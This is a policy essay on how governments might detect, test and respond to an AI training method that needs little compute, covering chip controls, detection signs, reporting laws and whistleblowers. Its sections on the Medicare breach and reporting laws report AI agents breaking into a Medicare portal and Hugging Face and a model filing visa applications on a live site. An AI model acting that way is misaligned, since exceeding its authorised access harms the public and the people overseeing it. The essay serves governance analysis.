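# What governments could do after a compute-cheap AI breakthrough

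## What a compute-cheap breakthrough is and which controls it would break

A compute-cheap breakthrough is a discovery that lets someone train transformative AI on a small fraction of the world's installed computer hardware. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power between states about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has announced such a discovery. Governments have reason to think about one in advance because most plans for restraining advanced AI rely on the fact that training a leading model today takes thousands of specialised chips, which a state can find and count.

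### Compute and why governments control chips

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. A chip half as fast as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, counts as half an H100-equivalent.

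Training creates a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware. Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that serve as AI chips) to train and only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who copies them has the model. Barnett argues that states should stop a dangerous model before it is trained, because nobody knows how to verify afterwards that every copy is gone.

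Governments chose to control AI through chips partly because a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and those factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Customs officers can also seize chips and inspectors can count them, whereas ideas and files can cross borders undetected. Most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Export controls rely on these facts, as do proposals for a compute cap, a legal limit on the FLOP of a training run or on the size of an unmonitored chip cluster.

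Barnett describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. The research restrictions are included because the threshold offers no protection once people can train a dangerous model below it. Barnett writes that if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

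### Gradual and sudden savings

Even without a breakthrough, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls every year, because researchers keep finding better network designs, training procedures and data. This is called algorithmic progress. Researchers measure it by estimating how many FLOP older methods would have needed to match a new model. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, when the company's 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶, a saving of a little over threefold.

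*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Barnett gives the range of published estimates as three to 60 times less compute a year. The top figure comes from Scher, also of MIRI, who looked at catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an ability that some model already has.

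The biggest single step on record is the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all current language models use. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at the rate they found. Other estimates differ widely because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares newer methods with the LSTM, the design that the transformer displaced. In a tiny run of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the tested methods together cut compute about 7.9-fold. When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the transformer alone cuts it 352-fold.

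Gradual compute savings give a regulator time to react. If the compute needed for training falls threefold a year, a cap stays effective as long as the law cuts the permitted FLOP to a third every year, which is unpleasant but possible. The second route to training with less compute is a new method that delivers its whole saving at once. A 1,000-fold saving equals a little over six years of threefold annual progress, so a cap with scheduled annual cuts would immediately be that far out of date. If gradual progress is 60-fold a year, it produces the same saving in only about 20 months, and the two routes are nearly the same for a legislature that needs longer than that to pass a law.

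### Byrnes's scenario

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes the extreme version of the sudden route in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He guesses that one consumer gaming card will be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers of language models were using in 2022. Once the new approach first does something impressive, he expects it to need 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast built on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

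If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system once the method is known. He accepts that it would be better for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what code they run, but thinks this would help only marginally. The research that worries him is done by people who experiment with toy models and post the results online, and he thinks it is so unlikely to be regulated that discussing the idea is a waste of time.

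These figures are guesses, as Byrnes says. He bases them on the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a rather small genome, little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He therefore argues that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that nobody has worked it out yet.

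Byrnes's argument supports some of his numbers much better than others. The genome limits how long the description of the algorithm can be, but not how much arithmetic a computer needs to imitate it. The gaming-card figure comes from his opinions about which computations the brain performs, which he does not defend in the essay. An algorithm with a short description can also take a long time to find or finish, so the 0 to 30 person-years depend on his belief that one simple core produces nearly all of the capability. Other researchers doubt even his starting point. Several network designs quite unlike the transformer now match it without clearly beating it, and some of these researchers take that as a sign that most of the remaining gains come from scale.

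### Whether someone would already have found it

The obvious objection to Byrnes is that somebody would have found a thousandfold saving by now, since AI companies spend billions of dollars on research and any of them would profit enormously from it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare where the profits are extreme, but gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

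He also used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize, and he explained this simply by saying it must be hard. In November 2026 a mathematician working with AI proved it. The example now supports his argument better, because a solution existed while able people with every incentive to find it missed it for more than 150 years. The proof is not evidence that a learning method that needs little compute exists. Mathematicians had strong numerical evidence for the hypothesis long before the proof, and the nearest equivalent for the learning method is the brain.

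The proof matters more for the question of who is searching. If AI can find what human researchers missed, their decades of failure are a weaker guide to the next few years. Byrnes expected language models to be a helpful tool in the search for a new approach, like a software library or a search engine. That now looks like an underestimate, which makes an early discovery more likely.

A second objection comes from the history of the field. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay published by the research institute Epoch AI, describes work by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab that sorted past advances by whether they help models of every size or only large ones. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, helped small networks in 2016 and still helps today. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did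 little for the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. The team then tested several methods on a cut-down GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three that work at any size gave a combined saving of about 3.5-fold. The transformer, which needs scale to show its advantage, gives a ten- to 50-fold gain in large runs, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to advances that need scale.

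On this evidence, a lone researcher with a desktop computer would struggle to discover an advance like the transformer, because a small test would show little or nothing. Such a method would also be useful mainly in large runs, where governments can still see the hardware. But the evidence is limited. Nearly all the advances the team identified as helping mainly at large scale were the transformer and some of its derivatives, so the sample is close to one. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. And Josephson acknowledges that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s probably give enough signal to spot a promising method, which puts discovery within reach of many universities and mid-sized companies.

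A freeze on compute would not stop the gradual route either. Davidson agrees that methods which improve with scale make past progress look faster than it would have been with a fixed stock of chips. He thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their runs grow only a few-fold in that time. In his invented example, fixing the stock of chips reduces the yearly saving in compute from a little over threefold to 2.5-fold.

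### The efficiency evidence of 2026

The newest data concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's prediction error is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score zero. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed the measure as a shared basis for safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76.

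Two days later METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, published an analysis of the same record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plotted 13 OpenAI models by release date and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A plot of loss against date can't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, since both lower the curve. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and followed with a series of larger runs. The timing fits what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said about the model released around the break, and nothing in the curve requires a new kind of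 method. Even this explanation would worry a regulator, because two years of progress at threefold a year make a ninefold compute saving, which outsiders would have seen arrive within months.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's progress came mostly from later training stages. He adds that a change in how the models split text into units may have distorted the comparison, and that there was little test data. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities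 for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Broader capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

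Smaller developers have produced evidence that separates method from scale. In September 2026 the start-up Magic plotted its models' loss against training FLOP instead of date. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open Chinese model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP and for about $0.5 million. The recipe used around half the compute that went into GPT-3 in 2020. The saving in FLOP ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked mathematical reasoning. Each tenfold increase in compute for Magic's own recipe, from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, lowered the loss on private code, from 0.246 to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194. On that test the better recipe was equivalent to more than one tenfold increase in compute but less than two.

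Magic began with a few big bets, but its compute saving came from tens of changes to the network, optimiser, training objective and data. Many tricks that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones. A rival could not reproduce the saving from one leaked sentence. The results in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also suggest that such savings are hard to copy. Patel and Han trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. If data continues to account for most of the savings, a secret would consist largely of a curated text collection, which is harder to steal than an equation.

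A small company can cut the compute it needs by a factor of tens within a few years. No published result comes near a thousandfold saving from one idea. Pachocki, who has seen more of the unpublished work than outside analysts have, thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

### Three scales of hardware

What a discovery breaks depends on how much hardware the new method still needs.

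| Scale | Hardware for training | Effect on chip-based controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre | More than 1,000 H100-equivalents for months | Existing thresholds are too high, but lower ones can work. Inspectors can still find the sites, and sales records still lead to the owners. |
| Server | Roughly ten to 1,000 H100-equivalents | Any useful threshold covers ordinary university and company clusters. Power use and satellite images no longer give a site away. Sales records and checks on cloud customers still help. |
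| Desktop | Fewer than ten H100-equivalents, down to one gaming card | Caps, inspections and export controls no longer prevent training. |

If a breakthrough cut the compute needed for training 1,000-fold, a run that now takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs would need ten to 100 over the same period, which is server scale. Fitting that run on a single GPU of the same kind would take a 10,000 to 100,000-fold reduction, and a gaming card would need a larger one because it is slower. Byrnes reaches desktop scale with a 1,000-fold reduction because he starts from the smaller models of 2022. Gradual efficiency gains would also eventually make it possible to train models as able as today's on a desktop, in about eight to ten years at threefold a year or two to three years at 60-fold. Transformative AI may need a larger run than any so far, which would lengthen both periods.

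Export controls fail earlier than the table suggests if a country already owns the chips. The controls restrict new sales, but a modest stock from past purchases is enough at server scale. Legislatures can set caps at any level, but lower caps bring more laboratories, hospitals and firms under inspection for work unrelated to dangerous AI.

All three scales describe training. With current methods, a model runs on a few chips even if training it took a whole data centre. A state facing a data-centre-scale discovery therefore has a server-scale or desktop-scale problem once someone copies the weights. Barnett cautions that this sharp difference between training and inference is a feature of how AI is built today and may blur. In Byrnes's scenario the difference has already disappeared, because the same gaming card does both.

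## How a government would learn that it has happened

A government can see a large AI project while it is under way, because the hardware is hard to hide. If a new method needs only a rack of servers or a gaming card, officials will probably learn of it afterwards, from a publication, a company, an insider or the damage somebody does with it.

### What gives a large project away

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that nobody can buy or run tens of thousands of AI chips inconspicuously. Their electricity use alone is a strong sign. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand need 1.4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a hospital or factory. A hundred use less than a large supermarket, and a gaming card uses about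 as much as a small electric heater.

| Sign | Who sees it | Data-centre scale | Server scale | Desktop scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Electricity companies | Clear for tens of thousands of chips, ambiguous near 1,000 | Lost among ordinary businesses | None |
| Buildings and cooling plant | Satellite analysts | Clear for the largest sites | None | None |
| Chip purchases | Sellers, customs | Large orders stand out | Looks like a university's order | A shop sale |
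| Cloud rental | Cloud companies | Stands out | Visible only if the company checks its customers | Not needed |
| Hiring | Rivals, recruiters | Dozens of known specialists move | A handful of people | Perhaps nobody |

Even the clear signs can be misleading, since a building full of chips may only be running finished models for customers. Heim and colleagues suggest checking its internet traffic, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. Smuggled chips may leave no sales or financial records, as Barnett points out, and a developer could spread one training run over several small sites. He suggests that internet providers could look for the resulting traffic between sites, though a competent operator might disguise it.

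Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think states can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects as long as training takes many thousands of chips, and they warn that this could change. A state that detects the hardware also learns only that someone is training something. If the discovery comes from a well-equipped company, satellites will already have found its data centre, and the images will not change when a researcher there finds a method that makes the data centre unnecessary.

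### Signs that remain at any scale

The most likely public sign is a paper or a code repository, since people who experiment with small models usually post their results online. Other researchers would see it within hours, and some would run the code the same day. A ministry might not hear for a week unless someone there has the job of reading new papers. Most claims of this kind turn out to be wrong or minor. The new method may have been compared with a badly tuned existing method, the training text may have included the test answers, or the gain may disappear in larger models, as Magic found with many of its own techniques.

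A government might also learn of a breakthrough from a product that performs better than its developer's known hardware should allow. Customers, competitors and outside testers would usually notice within days of release, but not if the company kept the model for its own use. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run cost about $5.6 million and used 2,048 chips. Investors reacted a month later, after DeepSeek had released a second model and a popular app, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. But the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, judged the saving to be about what the existing trend of falling costs predicted. A model that seems cheap may also have been trained on a stronger model's answers,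 so that most of the compute behind it goes uncounted, or its developer may own more chips than it admits.

Unexplained success is a later and weaker sign. A trading firm that kept beating the market would draw the attention of its brokers and then a financial regulator, over months. A cyber agency would learn of a series of computer break-ins only if the victims noticed them. A small group that suddenly published results in several sciences would quickly draw the attention of other scientists. But luck, inside information and ordinary skill produce the same patterns. So do AI models that anyone can rent, which now find software flaws and prove theorems. An investigator could connect a success to a new training method only by showing that the group had no access to the strong models already on sale, which is nearly impossible.

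The last sign is a change in researchers' behaviour. Barnett notes that few people can advance the leading edge of AI, so a state that recruited the best of them into a secret programme might be noticed. Colleagues would see them stop publishing, as nuclear physicists did in 1940, and an intelligence agency that already had a list of names could notice within months. But researchers also stop publishing when they join a start-up, sign a confidentiality agreement or have a child. The discoverer may not be on any list if the research needs only a desktop computer, and there may be no unusual hiring if AI systems do the research.

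### The Medicare breach

A company's own report is potentially the fastest and most detailed source, because the company knows what it has done. In practice it can be slow, as it was after an intrusion in 2026. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The delay can be divided into three parts, based on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out by date.

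OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. The company found it while reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of agent runs, a search it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI development platform, in July. It then waited 29 days. On 10 September its security team emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day, read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email, three months after the breach.

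Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before briefing the agencies in full, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

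The breach involved no new training method, and a laboratory would hardly need eight weeks to notice a thousandfold saving in compute, so the 29-day wait is more relevant. A company that wants to finish investigating before it says anything will always have another experiment to run, and a company with a valuable trade secret has a further reason to keep quiet that OpenAI did not have here. Companies sometimes go to a government early, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. The nine days inside the Australian government were avoidable too. Someone who discovered a new training method today would have no obvious person to call, and an email about it sent to an inbox for software flaws could easily reach someone who doesn't understand it.

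### What the law requires developers to report

California passed the first American state law on the most advanced models, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of these models, normally every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

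California's SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

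A compute-cheap breakthrough is not an incident of any of these kinds, so even a giant company would have no duty to report one. It also wouldn't have to report an incident with the resulting model, because the law only encourages reports for models below 10²⁶ operations. A thousandfold saving would reduce a run of 10²⁶ operations to 10²³. Magic's efficient recipe, which uses about half the compute of GPT-3, is roughly 600 times below that threshold.

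California's law does not cover a small laboratory that has never trained a model above the compute threshold. The legislature excluded such laboratories deliberately, though it wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers among the advantages of such thresholds, but recommends a way of updating them because better algorithms can reduce the compute an advanced model needs. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that include incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

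The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. After that it must report serious incidents, which again means harm that has already happened, "without undue delay". The law's code of practice, which most leading Western developers signed in 2025, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

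Unlike California, the EU can apply its stricter rules to a model below the compute threshold because of the model's abilities or reach. The Commission makes that decision, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to models that may qualify. But the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would not require a laboratory to report a breakthrough before it had a product.

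The US federal government has told AI developers to report incidents, but no statute backs the demand. President Biden's 2023 order made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it. In October 2026 the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. This followed Anthropic's report that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official was still designing the disclosure process, and that the incident practices published by three federal agencies were voluntary.

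PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities. This is closer to what a government would need after a breakthrough, because the duty to report would not depend on anyone having been harmed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September.

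Britain has no dedicated AI law, and the UK AI Security Institute, the government's team of technical evaluators, relies on voluntary agreements with companies. Australia may go further. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misbehaving agents. These reports, too, would be triggered by an incident.

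Rules also depend on companies following them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released models without publishing promised risk assessments and may have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

If a company keeps a discovery to itself, an employee may be the only person in a position to tell the government. Colleagues of the discoverer would know within days. How soon they would speak depends on what they could lose by it, and one who does speak may have seen only part of the work or be in a dispute with the employer. Insiders can still have a large effect. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, one researcher's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for a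 bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety.

SB 53 bars developers above its compute threshold from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments.

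An engineer who trains models would be among the first to see a drastic saving, but probably does not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. Employees whom SB 53 does not cover can use California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of illegal conduct, and finding a cheaper way to train a model is legal. SB 53 also does not protect someone working in a university laboratory that has never trained a large model.

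In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), from the Associated Press, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the three of a breach of trust, saying an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the information was.

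Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed his dismissal on the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

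The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company needs to control who sees its methods, especially a method that could let thousands of people train a dangerous model, because a careless conversation with an outsider could leak it. But a policy that does this can also scare employees out of mentioning the method to anyone. Either way, SB 53 does not protect a covered employee's conversation with METR, because private evaluators are not among the recipients the law lists. An employee who wants that protection has to go to an official, and few officials could judge whether a training method is as good as the employee thinks.

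### Testing a claimed breakthrough

A government can test a claimed breakthrough by training one model with the new method and another with the best existing method, then comparing them under equal conditions. To check a laboratory's claim of a thousandfold reduction in training compute, evaluators would choose a test score and measure how many FLOP each method needs to reach it. If the old method needs 10²³ FLOP and the new one needs 10²⁰, the reduction at that score is 1,000-fold.

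For the comparison to be fair, the old method needs as much tuning as the new one, and the evaluators need test material that neither model can have seen. They have to count all the compute, including the runs that produced any machine-written training text, which EU law already includes in its total. They should also start training from random weights, because a model that starts from somebody else's trained weights benefits from the compute already spent on them. Models with the same prediction error can differ widely in ability, so the evaluators also need tests of the ability that worries them.

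The compute saving must hold as training runs get bigger. A single small run could mislead in either direction, because many techniques help less at larger scales, while the transformer's advantage grows. Evaluators would therefore compare the new method with the standard one at perhaps four sizes, each ten times the last. Even then, they would be extrapolating from small models to a transformative one.

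At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one H100 finishes the 10²⁰ FLOP run in about three days. The old method's 10²³ FLOP run takes 100 H100s about a month. Evaluators could save most of that time by comparing against published models whose training compute is known, though the result would be less precise. A government with a modest cluster and a dozen competent people could have a first answer within a week or two.

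People competent to run the test are the scarcer resource. The obvious agency for the job in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In Britain it is the AI Security Institute. Both employ people who can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, and their published work is mostly of that kind. Training a model from scratch with an unfamiliar method takes different skills, and most people who have them work for companies that would want the method. A government that borrows these people has to show them the method and cannot make them forget it. If one idea accounts for the whole saving in compute, they could pass it on in a single conversation.

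Evaluators could test the developer's code without learning its method. They would supply a sealed machine that counts operations, the test questions and the training text, and the developer would load its code and remove it afterwards. To stop the developer from bringing in an already trained model, the evaluators could cap the code at a few megabytes, since the weights of a capable model take up gigabytes. This works for a new learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects, but it works badly if the compute saving comes from better data, as Patel and Han found for most recent progress. The developer would then have to bring its own training text, which the evaluators would have to inspect.

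If the method is already public, keeping the government's own tests secret has little benefit, and outsiders will test the claim anyway. In July 2023 a South Korean team posted papers claiming that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Laboratories around the world made their own samples, and within about four weeks they had shown that impurities explained the most striking results. If the claim had been true, all of those laboratories would have learned how to make the material in the same four weeks.

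### False alarm or delay

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an evidence dilemma in which rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. It recommends making companies produce more evidence and letting governments check it. This suits risks that build up over years. If a method is published and runs on a desktop, however, the time a government has to act may be shorter than the time needed to replicate the method.

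Suppose acting on a false report does harm F, waiting when the report is true does extra harm D, and the probability that the report is true is p. Acting does less harm on average when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + D). If waiting would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is justified when the chance that the report is true exceeds one per cent. If the two harms are equal, the report has to be more likely true than false.

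F varies widely from one measure to another. Asking a laboratory to hold back a paper for two weeks while evaluators test the method does little harm, so a weak report justifies it. Seizing computers or closing university clusters is very disruptive, and a government that did so over another LK-99 would find fewer people willing to believe its next warning. D depends on who has the method. If one company holds it and can keep it secret, a month of testing does little harm. Once the code is online, more copies spread every hour, but much of the harm can no longer be prevented, so a government considering a drastic step has to show that it would still achieve something.

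Barnett thinks it may be difficult or impossible to know when governments are about to lose their ability to restrain AI, and he recommends erring on the side of caution. The balance of risks supports this for quiet measures, but his argument overlooks a drawback of a visible emergency response. Laboratories around the world would learn from it that a method needing little compute probably exists, which is often the most useful thing a rival could learn.

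## Estimating how many people could repeat it

Once a government has good reason to believe a report, it first needs to estimate how many other people could repeat the result, because its later options depend on that number. If only a few hundred organisations own enough hardware, officials can telephone all of them, but they cannot hope to inspect ten million households. In that case the government has to rely on defence and, if the method is still secret, on keeping it secret.

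### How long a training run takes

The estimate starts with the time a training run would take on a given set of chips:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data or for one another, and 50% is a common assumption. The rated speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training.

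Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary AI servers. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic they perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A run of 10²² FLOP takes them about 630,000 seconds, or seven days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100 times larger and takes two years.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use these two run sizes as the limits in a draft treaty. The treaty would require states to monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take eight years to do that much computation.

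The formula gives a best case for anyone copying the result. Using 16-bit arithmetic would double every run time, and 25% utilisation would double it again, so the seven-day run would take four weeks. The model must also fit in the chips' memory, and the work must divide well between them.

The formula also assumes that the new method suits graphics chips, which perform many identical operations at once. In 2019, researchers at Rice University and Intel trained one kind of network 3.5 times as fast on an ordinary 44-core processor as on a leading Nvidia chip. They did this by calculating only the small part of the network that each example activated. Few people adopted the technique, which speeds up training little when most of a network is active. But if a breakthrough worked this way, a count of AI chips would miss most of the machines that could run it.

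### Two guesses at the training requirement

Nobody can measure the FLOP an undiscovered method would need, so researchers usually start from the human brain, the one system known to reach human ability. They multiply the brain's speed by the time a person spends learning. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match what the brain does. A person is awake for about 4 × 10⁸ seconds before turning 18, which gives 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A published rough figure for a lifetime of learning is 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

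Sixteen H100s would take about seven months to perform 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take 190 years at the same utilisation. On this estimate, a university department could repeat a breakthrough that let AI learn as efficiently as a person, but someone with a home computer could not.

Byrnes's guess is far lower, at a thousandth of the compute that language model developers used in 2022. Training Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The same gaming card would finish that in about 19 months.

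The two guesses differ by a factor of 120, well within the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith's estimates, based on the brain's cells and connections, ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A lifetime of learning takes 3 × 10²¹ FLOP at the low end, almost exactly Byrnes's figure, and 3 × 10²⁵ at the high end. Both guesses also leave out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, which a programmer would have to design in or make up for with extra training.

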